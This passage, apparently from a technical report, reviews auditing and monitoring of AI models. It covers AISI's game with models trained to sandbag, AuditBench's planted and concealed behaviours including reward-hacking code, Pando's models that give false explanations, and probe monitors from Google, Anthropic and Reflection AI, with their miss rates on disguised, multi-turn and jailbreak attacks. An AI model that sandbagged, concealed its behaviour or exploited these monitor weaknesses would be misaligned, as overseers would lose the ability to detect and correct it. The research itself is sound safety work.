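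The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running probes, and correctly classified one of the five models. It suspected all three honest models. It also wrote that it was confident "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

The blue team trained probes on activations from models told to play an honest or a dishonest character. The probes were right about Cedar, which scored high for dishonesty on task after task. But they also fired on double negatives, which the red team had trained Oak and an honest model called Baobab to use. The blue team noticed this but had no clean way to correct for it, and it didn't trust the probes enough to act on Cedar's scores. It might have helped to test the probes in advance by having a model rewrite a few hundred honest answers with double negatives and measuring how far the scores rose.

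In one check that did work, the team instructed each model to underperform and watched whether the probe's scores rose. They didn't rise on Oak, so the team discarded that probe, and later analysis confirmed that it was no use for detecting Oak's sandbagging.

In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the blue team could also fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question brought back its hidden ability, and the team's score rose to two out of five. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, where it would also have worked. But honest models sometimes improved too, by 10 percentage points in one case, so the method is better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. That may be enough for an evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do, but it would not be enough for a regulator accusing a company of concealment.

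### AuditBench

AISI's main game had one blue team and five models, which is too few to compare tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) uses an AI agent as the investigator so that the same audit can be run thousands of times. It plants 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3, the model used in the open replication of Anthropic's auditing game. Some, such as constant flattery, are easy to notice, while others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of foreign policy, appear only in particular circumstances.

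The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the behaviour had appeared. They then trained every model to hide its behaviour. The milder version of this training had the model imitate answers that gave nothing away, and the stronger version also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two levels of concealment make 56 models. According to a summary by Sheshadri and colleagues, document-trained models revealed their behaviour in response to about 51 per cent of test prompts before the concealment training, and about 2 per cent after the stronger version.

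The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. It ended each audit by submitting up to ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. This is a lenient standard, because a successful report could contain nine wrong guesses. The investigator audited every model 16 times with each configuration, for 11,648 audits in total.

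With chat alone, the investigator won 35.5 per cent of the time. Three black-box tools did much better, but only with help:

- Text completion drops the chat format and lets the model continue a piece of raw text. It won 58.0 per cent of the time when a second AI model generated many varied prompts for it.
- User sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation as it did in Anthropic's auditing game, won 53.2 per cent of the time with generated prompts.
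- Prefilling puts the first words of a response into the model's mouth. With generated prompts, it won 51.6 per cent of the time.

Without the generated prompts, these tools scored between 34.5 and 35.0 per cent, no better than chat. The investigator was bad at using them. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it, and it often prefilled responses with words the model would probably have chosen anyway. The second model used the tools for the investigator, running a varied set of prompts and returning all the results.

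Text completion also suited models that had learned their behaviour from documents, because such a model will readily write more of the same kind of document when given a suitable opening. On these models, generated text completion succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, even against the stronger concealment.

User sampling was the best way to find a behaviour that depends on who is asking. Some of the models gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally, so an auditor who never claimed to work at Anthropic would see nothing odd. But when the investigator had these models write users' messages, they wrote as users who said they worked there. The investigator then made the same claim, compared the responses with those to other users, and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 audits of the models with milder concealment. None of the internal tools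 helped with this behaviour.

### Where the internal tools helped

AuditBench included five internal tools. Two of them steer the model, one towards honesty and the other towards confession. Another is a sparse autoencoder. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the words that the model would predict if it stopped there. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their benefit depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

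| How the target learned | Concealment | Average effect of internal tools, compared with chat alone | Generated text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Up from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent | 86.6 per cent |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points | 82.6 per cent |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Almost none | Modest gain |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points | Little or no gain |

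The first row is a good reason to run the added-value test against the best black-box method. The interpretability tool added nearly 7 points over chat, but a cheaper tool with no access to activations added 46.

There are two plausible explanations for why internal tools help only on the easiest group. First, documents describe the behaviour in words, so a model trained on them has probably learned a concept that an autoencoder or an oracle can detect. A model trained on demonstrations may have learned the behaviour without any such description. Second, the autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle read activations from only 50 generic prompts, and a behaviour that occurs only in special situations may not show up in them. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately.

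The way the tools were developed may explain part of the pattern. They were tuned on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder concealment, so those 12 don't count as new models for testing the tools. The paper's showcase example for sparse autoencoders is one of the 12, a document-trained model with a bias against AI regulation. The investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, in 8 with the autoencoder, which surfaced features about AI governance, and in 15 with generated text completion. Tuning can't explain the whole pattern, because demonstration-trained models made up half of the 12 and the internal tools barely helped on those.

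On the hardest group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and the best did only 2.1 points better. Even that gain could be luck, because each tool had only 224 audits on this group, which gives a standard error of nearly 3 points.

### Why accurate evidence went to waste

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator, by asking a judge model whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap, and underuse of the tools explains only part of it.

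Sometimes the investigator had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. The autoencoder found a strong clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never looked for the cheating. In another case, summaries of test conversations plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as it talked, but the investigator mistook this for flattery.

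Tools also distracted the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on these false confessions. With steering, it succeeded only 22.3 per cent of the time, far less than with no extra tool. Petri, an automated tester, mostly tried scenarios about sabotage, and investigators who read its summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those with chat alone. Petri did help them notice when a model deferred to users who were wrong, which they found in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 without it. But they missed a bias about animal welfare that investigators with chat alone nearly always found.

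Some of this gap may be due to the weakness of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that it may narrow as investigators improve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders helped a newer investigator, though on a single target. An auditing team can measure the gap by giving the people or agents who will use the tool its output on models with known faults, and counting how many of the faults they identify.

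### Pando and the value of asking

Auditors can also credit a tool with a finding that came from their own questions. Suppose an auditor sees an autoencoder feature about recipes and asks the model about recipes, and the answer reveals what the auditor was looking for. If routine questions would have produced the same answer, the autoencoder added nothing. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder, and its benchmark controls for it by varying what a model reveals when asked.

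Researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions according to a secret rule. Each case consisted of ten facts, and the rule used between one and four of them. For example, a model might decide to break a safety policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned no explanations, and the rest learned to give a confident false explanation that cited different facts, such as the user's lack of authorisation.

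One AI model then received ten decisions, along with the output of one tool or none, and wrote down its guess at the rule. A second model applied that guess to 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
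| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model to explain itself was the best method when it answered truthfully, but when it lied, its explanation was worse than having none. Gradients, which estimate how much the decision would change if each fact changed slightly, helped in all three groups, as did relevance patching, a refinement of the same idea. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any group.

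In another comparison, a simple program searched for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions, without looking inside the model or querying it. It scored 78.5 per cent on the models that lied, practically the same as relevance patching, which makes even the successful tools look less impressive. The program had the unfair advantage of knowing what form the rule took, but its score suggests that better reasoning from ordinary test results can be worth as much as internal access.

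Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let I be the information that the tool's output carries about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already has from the past decisions, the model's explanation and the new case itself. Then, for the best possible predictor,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

with I measured in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. If I is 0.005, the tool can add at most 5 percentage points. If I is zero, it can add nothing, however interesting its output looks.

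Most of the tools seem to have failed because they measured what the model represented rather than what it used. Zhong and colleagues tested whether each tool's scores separated the facts in the rule from the irrelevant ones. Gradients and relevance patching did so with an AUROC above 0.79, while the autoencoder's scores were at chance. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, regardless of whether the rule used it.

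Internal access helped most when test results were scarce. With three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching added about 10 percentage points of accuracy for models that explained nothing or lied. This suggests that auditors should save internal tools for behaviours that are hard to test repeatedly, such as what an agent does on a task that takes days. But the gain was smaller on the hardest rules. For models that explained nothing, it was about 6.5 points when the rule had two or three facts and 3.6 points when it had four (from 57.2 to 60.8 per cent). An AI research agent then spent 25 hours trying to improve the methods and added only another point or two.

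Pando is a favourable setting in some respects, because the relevant facts have labels and the model is tiny by current standards. Real auditors can choose their next question based on the last answer, which the benchmark doesn't allow. Both Pando and AuditBench used autoencoders trained on the original model rather than the altered copy. In the repeat of Anthropic's auditing game, that kind of difference decided whether the autoencoder was useful, so these results are mainly evidence against off-the-shelf autoencoders.

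### From planted faults to natural ones

Almost all of these scores come from behaviours that researchers planted, and natural faults could be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of what a model represents, whereas a fault that develops over months of ordinary training may be more spread out. The sleeper-agent probes have the same limitation.

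Natural faults could also be easier to find. AISI's red team trained its sandbagging models to underperform directly, so they never needed to reason about doing so. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that works out for itself that it should underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, and might have a clearer internal concept of what it is doing. But it might also adapt to the auditors' efforts, which Cedar couldn't do.

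Nobody knows which effect is larger, but AuditBench gives some idea of how much it could matter. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. The groups differed only in how the researchers trained the same 14 behaviours, yet this 29-point gap is larger than the one between chat alone and the best tool. A detection rate for one kind of planted behaviour is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for another kind, let alone for natural faults.

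Tools can also be tested on models with emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in ways that nobody trained it to. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron before and after training in such models and in models with ordinary backdoors, and found that this helped an auditor discover the hidden behaviour. This method requires a copy of the model from before the fault appeared, which is another reason for companies to keep checkpoints.

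The best test cases would be natural faults that somebody has already confirmed by other means. Anthropic has at least one, in the early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in other languages. A company could mix such a checkpoint with others that lack the fault, give them all to auditors who don't know about the fault, and see whether their tools help them find its cause. A dozen such cases would be too few for precise error rates but would probably be more informative than another hundred planted behaviours.

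### Neurons, autoencoders and standards that name a method

The poor results for sparse autoencoders are part of a longer dispute about which parts of a network an auditor should read. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers built sparse autoencoders to separate such mixtures into single concepts.

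In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, especially on kinds of prompts missing from the training data. The team then made autoencoders a lower priority. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that explanations built from plain neurons need no more parts than those built from autoencoder features.

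*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Cammarata had helped to popularise the older view that many neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that he now thinks the cats-and-cars neuron was detecting a V shape common to both.

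Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. Critics quoted in the same news report are more sceptical. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings, and Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch.

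Work from Anthropic's fellows programme in November supports part of Cammarata's case with a different measurement. An MLP's output is a sum in which each neuron contributes one fixed list of numbers v, multiplied by its activation a:

MLP(ℓ) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what a neuron contributes to the model's computation, whereas earlier researchers mostly studied what makes it fire. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

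Even if individual neurons are readable, there may be too many to read. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the specialised parts of one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models. Within each family of standard models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. An average rise of 2.9 per cent in prediction error could also hide a complete failure on some rare behaviour, and auditors are often looking for rare behaviours.

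For an audit, how well a unit works matters more than how natural it is. Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons detect harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Single neurons also steer models about as well as trained methods do. They need no labels or extra training, so they seem a good first tool for an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for. For a known danger with plenty of examples, a trained classifier is still the better choice.

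The dispute is a strong argument against regulation that names a method. A standard written in 2024 might well have required a sparse autoencoder analysis. Companies would still be producing one today, at some expense, even though researchers at Google DeepMind, Goodfire and Anthropic have moved much of their effort elsewhere. The change is still under way. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term aim of breaking models down into components to monitoring misalignment that models don't express and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

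A better standard would set the result a tool has to achieve. For example, it could require a company that relies on internal readings to find at least 80 per cent of the faults in a set of models it has never seen, with no more than a stated number of false alarms, and to do better than black-box testing on the same budget. The company could use neurons, autoencoders or a new method, but it should still have to name the method and version so that others can repeat the work.

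This approach requires somebody to build the test models, keep them secret and replace them when they leak. AISI would be a good candidate, since its red team has already done this once. Until there are more test cases with naturally occurring faults, a company could pass by becoming good at finding planted ones.

### Shared guidelines for reviewing the evidence

Regulators also need a way to find out when a method they have accepted proves flawed. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study established that both were partly right and that their methods had made the two explanations impossible to compare. An auditor who had read only one of the first two studies would have had no reason to doubt it.

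They propose a public platform where researchers can attach replications, failed attempts and criticisms to published work at any time. Much of this material already exists but is scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages. Guidelines would develop from whatever proved useful, and experts would check them. The first examples overlap heavily with the six tests: trying held-out and counterfactual inputs, reporting negative cases, running the method on null baselines, and following up correlations with interventions. They also add a check for sparse autoencoders. Auditors should measure how many examples of its concept a feature misses, because a correctly labelled feature can still fail to fire on some of them.

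Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, and they warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of rigour. This approach is sensible for researchers, but a regulator can't hold a company to a document that keeps changing. Publishing dated editions would solve this, with each audit stating which edition it followed.

The proposal's most useful idea for regulators is a record of which claims depend on which others. If a company's safety case relies on a probe, and the probe relies on a published method, someone should review the safety case when that method fails to replicate. A public platform can keep this record for open models. For closed models, the replications and dependencies would often be confidential, so the regulator would have to keep a private record and check it against the public one.

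## Building a monitor that reads activations

If a team knows which harm to monitor for and has plenty of examples of it, the main attraction of a trained probe is its low cost. The obvious alternative, having a second language model read every conversation, could double the cost of the service if that model is about as capable as the first. A probe reuses activations that the first model already computes to answer, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic.

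Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, work out how little that is. A linear probe that reads 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each does one multiplication and one addition per number:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate language model with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token. The probe does about 21,000 times less arithmetic.

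*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed public account of building such a monitor. The team trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed on Gemini. They also report at length on the designs that failed, which is at least as useful to anyone building a monitor as reading about the ones that worked.

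### Choosing the harm and collecting examples

Cyberattacks are hard to detect because a request to find the weak points in a program may come from an attacker or from the person who has to fix them, and both requests look much like ordinary programming. Kramár and colleagues therefore collected three kinds of example: attacks, ordinary prompts, and "hard negatives", which are harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax. Without hard negatives, a probe could score well just by detecting talk about security, and it would then block many of the people who defend computer systems.

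Their training set was surprisingly small, at 3,175 examples. Only 41 of these were attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation.

Teams looking for rarer harms may have only a handful of real cases. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, from the research group FAR.AI, studied this situation using spam and dishonesty. With one to ten real cases, probes trained on many harmless examples did better on average than probes trained on equal numbers of each kind. Adding cases written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probe worse.

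The test data should differ from the training data, because real users' prompts will. Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold using ordinary prompts unrelated to programming, then tested it on ordinary prompts that were all about programming. They also built prompts of up to about a million tokens by surrounding a short request with whole code repositories. This was a severe test, because most of the probes had trained only on short prompts, but it was realistic for a model that people use to work on large programs.

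### Choosing the layer and training the probe

The Gemini probes read one layer, halfway through the model. Because there was only one layer to save, the team could store its activations on disk and test new designs quickly without running Gemini again. Most of the designs first send each token's activation x through a small two-layer network, which produces a shorter list of numbers y, and then compute scores from y.

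Anthropic's probe reads every layer at once. Cunningham and colleagues found that it missed more attacks when it read fewer layers. Storing activations from more layers takes more space, so they recommend recomputing the activations during training instead. Kramár and colleagues did not test an all-layer probe, so it's unclear how much detection performance Google gave up for the convenience of reading a single layer.

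A probe's training starts from random numbers, which partly determine the result. The Google team trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest error on a separate validation set. Compared with a typical version, this reduced the error on the test data by 0.8 percentage points on average, and by 0.3 points or less for half the designs. The best design beat the simplest one by 3.9 points, so a team with limited time should spend it on the design rather than on repeated training.

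### Combining the token scores

A probe produces a score for every token, and the monitor needs one verdict for the whole prompt. The simplest method is to take the average. For a prompt of n tokens, with x_j for the activation at token j:

mean score = (1/n) Σ_j w · x_j

Averaging a probe's scores across tokens works for short prompts and fails almost completely for long ones. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores +5, each harmless token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. A 100-token request averages +5 on its own. Put the same request into 899,900 tokens of harmless code, and the average drops to about −0.999, almost the same as the code's own −1. In Google's tests, the linear probe with averaging missed 99.13 per cent of the attacks in long prompts.

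An attention probe computes a weighted average, and learns which tokens should count for more. It has two learned lists of numbers, q for the weights and v for the scores:

attention score = Σ_j exp(q · y_j)(v · y_j) / Σ_j exp(q · y_j)

This takes little compute as a conversation grows, because the monitor only has to store the two sums and update them with each new token. But in a very long prompt, the harmless tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones. Even if each of the 100 harmful tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, they make up only a tenth of the total weight, and the average is about −0.4. The attention probe missed 87.88 per cent of the long attacks.

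Taking the maximum avoids this problem altogether:

maximum score = max_j (v · y_j)

However much harmless text surrounds the request, its highest-scoring token keeps its score. Kramár and colleagues call this design MultiMax, because it uses several lists v and adds up the maximum for each. Unfortunately, a million tokens also provide a million chances for a harmless one to score highly by accident. The design they selected for further work is a compromise. It computes the attention score within every run of ten consecutive tokens, and then takes the highest result:

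rolling score = max_t [ Σ_j exp(q · y_j)(v · y_j) / Σ_j exp(q · y_j) ], with j running from t − 9 to t

A single stray token is now less likely to trigger an alarm, because the tokens around it usually lower the average. But a harmful sentence still stands out in a prompt of any length.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
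| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Rolling windows (the selected design) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text | 13.42% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

The attention probe caught the long attacks after training on long prompts, so the architecture can handle them. But the activations no longer fitted in the training hardware's memory, and training cost 22 times as much. Google also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search about 2,500 designs. The search produced variants of MultiMax without being given one as an example, and its best design had a test error of 2.53 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe's.

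The last column is a weighted average in which flagging an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as missing an attack, a sensible choice for a product with many innocent users. A monitor can therefore have a low overall error and still miss many attacks. The selected probe missed 26.25 per cent of the attacks spread over several turns, compared with 13.51 per cent for Flash, and 42.46 per cent of the attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them, compared with 20.65 per cent for Flash. It did better than Flash on a collection of publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), missing 2.41 per cent compared with 8.74 per cent.

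The probe came close to Flash on the measure Google cared about most but was noticeably worse on some kinds of attack. These results date from January 2026, and newer language models may well be better classifiers.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A monitoring team doesn't have to choose between the two. It can run the probe on everything and call on the language model only when the probe is unsure. Google's version has two thresholds:

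- if the probe's score is at or below τ₁, let the prompt through;
- if it lies between τ₁ and τ₂, ask the language model and accept its answer;
- if it is at or above τ₂, flag the prompt without asking.

The combination can be more accurate than the language model alone, because the probe is sometimes right about the extreme cases where the language model is wrong. In Google's tests, the lowest error came from passing about 8 per cent of prompts to Flash, although the figure in one of the paper's appendices is about 3 per cent. The error bars are wide, so more data could easily change the ranking of the combinations.

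With c for the cost of each monitor per prompt and f for the share passed on, the average cost is

C = c(probe) + f × c(language model)

The first term is close to zero, so if all prompts were equally long, passing on 8 per cent would cut the cost to about a twelfth of having Flash read everything. Kramár and colleagues report a larger saving, with the combination outperforming Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Prompt length may explain some of the difference, since checking a short prompt costs far less than checking a million tokens of code.

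### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic reached a similar design, but started with monitors that read text. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one language model to check what users wrote and another to check what the assistant wrote. They trained both on examples generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. The system was robust, but it refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic and added 23 per cent to computing costs.

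Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its question, because some answers look harmless without the question. This made the system more robust but required 50 per cent more compute. They then added a smaller language model that screened traffic first and passed about 10 per cent of it to the classifier. Finally, they replaced the smaller model with a linear probe.

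Replacing the first of the two language models with a probe cut compute to about an eighth of its previous level, as Anthropic reports, and to about a fortieth of what running the single classifier on everything requires. The first model had used about 77 per cent of the compute because it had to read everything, whereas the probe uses almost none. The probe also passed on only about 5.5 per cent of traffic instead of 10, which nearly halved the remaining 23 per cent.

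Anthropic's probe also watches the answer as the model writes it, which makes training harder. The label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with several hundred harmless tokens. If the probe had to predict the final label at every token, it would learn to be suspicious of harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by weighting the training error at each token according to the probe's own score. With z_t for the score, averaged over 16 tokens, and τ for a constant that sets how sharply the weights differ:

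weight at token t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k / τ)

Tokens with low scores get very little weight, so the probe can give a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange without penalty. In an exchange that is harmless throughout, any token with a high score gets a large weight, and training strongly lowers that score. The weighting and the averaging each reduced the number of attacks that got through, and combining them worked best.

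On about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the probe nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than either alone, and better than combining two language models, because the probe and the language model tend to make different mistakes. For this reason, when the probe sends an exchange to the classifier, Anthropic combines their scores, weighting the probe's at 55 per cent and the classifier's at 45 per cent, whereas Google lets the second stage overrule the first.

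Anthropic ran the finished system silently alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. It would have refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic, which means the second stage cleared more than 99 of every 100 exchanges the probe passed on. Those false alarms used only a little computing time.

OpenAI also uses the layered approach to monitor its own agents inside the company. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) calls activation probes "layer 0". The higher layers are, in order, a model that reviews the agents' actions, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and human staff.

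### Labelling passages instead of conversations

An AI agent may work for hours, so an alarm that indicates only that something went wrong somewhere in 200,000 tokens is of limited use. It doesn't show whether the model has just agreed to a harmful request or refused it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a probe that Reflection AI built for its Beam model.

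A language model divided about 52,000 training conversations into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled each passage separately. To choose a label, it answered a fixed series of questions about the company's policy on cyberattacks, and it left the passage unlabelled if its answers conflicted. This produced over a million labelled passages. Detection improved as the amount of training data increased, and was still improving when all the data had been used.

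The probe scores every token and has a small memory, a list of 128 numbers m that it updates as it goes:

m_t = (1 − g_t) m_(t−1) + g_t c_t

Here c_t is new information from the current activation, and g_t, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old memory c_t replaces. A score can therefore depend on something the user said an hour ago, but the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the conversation. The probe has about 350,000 weights.

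Labelling each passage made the probe much better at picking out harmful requests. In a matched comparison, the researchers trained the same design once with a label for each passage and once with a single label for each conversation. They scored both on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, counting only settings with a false positive rate of up to 10 per cent. The probe with passage labels scored 0.900 at picking out harmful requests, compared with 0.641 for the other. But the probe with conversation labels was slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, scoring 0.958 to 0.947. A team that only wants to choose conversations for later review could skip labelling passages.

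The headline comparison is with text monitors. With each monitor calibrated to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless validation conversations, the probe detected 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, detected 72.7 per cent by reading the text. This is an impressive result for such a small classifier, but it overstates the probe's advantage in a few ways:

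- The probe also flagged more harmless passages, 10.83 per cent to Kimi's 7.21. It still did better when the researchers compared the two at equal false positive rates.
- For whole conversations the gap nearly disappears, with the probe detecting 94.1 per cent of the harmful ones and Kimi 92.6. It opens up again at a stricter setting that allows 1 per cent of false alarms, where the figures are 80.2 and 64.9 per cent.
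- The same labelling process produced the training data and the test data. The probe had a million examples of that labeller's judgement to learn from, while Kimi had only a written policy and one attempt at each passage.

A fairer comparison would use a language model trained on the same labels. Anthropic made this kind of comparison, and the language model performed slightly better.

Text monitors also did better on material unlike the probe's training data. Of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, the probe flagged 0.56 per cent and the three text monitors flagged between 0 and 0.09 per cent. However, the text monitors judged each whole session, so they had fewer chances to raise a false alarm. On short, isolated requests, all three text monitors outperformed the probe at low false positive rates. In Reflection AI's own test set, the probe performed worse on real deployment conversations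 than on synthetic ones.

### Probes and text monitors compared

Probes need far less computation than text monitors, but they still slow the system down. When Alfano and colleagues ran their probe on the same four processors as Beam with 64 users at once, the system produced 4.8 per cent less text per second. Adding a fifth processor just for the probe reduced the loss to 0.6 per cent but required 25 per cent more hardware, so sharing is more efficient. A probe also takes more work to set up. It needs labelled examples of each harm and works only with the model whose activations it learned from, whereas a team can give a text monitor a new policy by rewriting its instructions. For a small service or a newly discovered harm, a text monitor is probably the better choice.

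A probe can raise an alarm mid-sentence, before the user sees the text or an agent runs a command. Text monitors can also check an answer in parts, but each check requires running another language model. On shared processors, holding back each token until the probe had scored it raised the typical wait for Beam's first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds, a difference few users would notice. Scoring every token doesn't guarantee an early alarm. The probe raised its first alarm before or during the first harmful passage in 1,865 of the test set's 2,828 harmful conversations, later in 795 and never in 168. A late alarm may still prevent further harm, but an agent may already have run a harmful command.

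A text monitor's verdicts are easier to question than a probe's, because a language model can write out its reasons and cite the rule the user appears to have broken. A probe gives only a number and the token at which the number rose, so a reviewer has to read the passage to work out the reason. Written reasons save reviewers time and give a blocked customer something to appeal against, although they may not be the reasons that produced the verdict. The two-stage design also helps here, because a language model will have checked most conversations before they reach a person.

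Anyone with a transcript can run a text monitor on any model and use it to check for any harm they can describe. But a text monitor can only check what the model writes down, and models may be writing down less of their reasoning. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that, according to safety researchers, OpenAI's Astra seems to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Probes can look for things the model doesn't write down, as Goodfire's probes do for cheating on tasks, but Alfano and colleagues leave open whether they would work against a model that is trying to evade them.

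*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes "prompted probing", which combines prompting and probing by asking the model a question about the text and training a probe on the resulting activations. This takes more compute than an ordinary probe, because the model has to process the question, but it focuses the model on the property the monitor is meant to detect.

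None of these monitors stops a determined attacker. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Anthropic's finished system held up better. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, paid red-teamers found one serious vulnerability, and nobody found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. But at the previous version's rate, that many attempts would have turned up only about 1.7 serious vulnerabilities, so the improvement could easily be luck. Experts working outside that programme had also broken the previous version completely, using automated tools and considerable effort.

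Reflection AI's figures have a similar limitation, because the attacker never received feedback from the probe. When the researchers replayed recorded attacks on Beam, the share that succeeded without raising an alarm fell from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent, but at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours they tested. An attacker that could see which attempts raised an alarm would probably do better.

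## Setting the alarm threshold and keeping it valid

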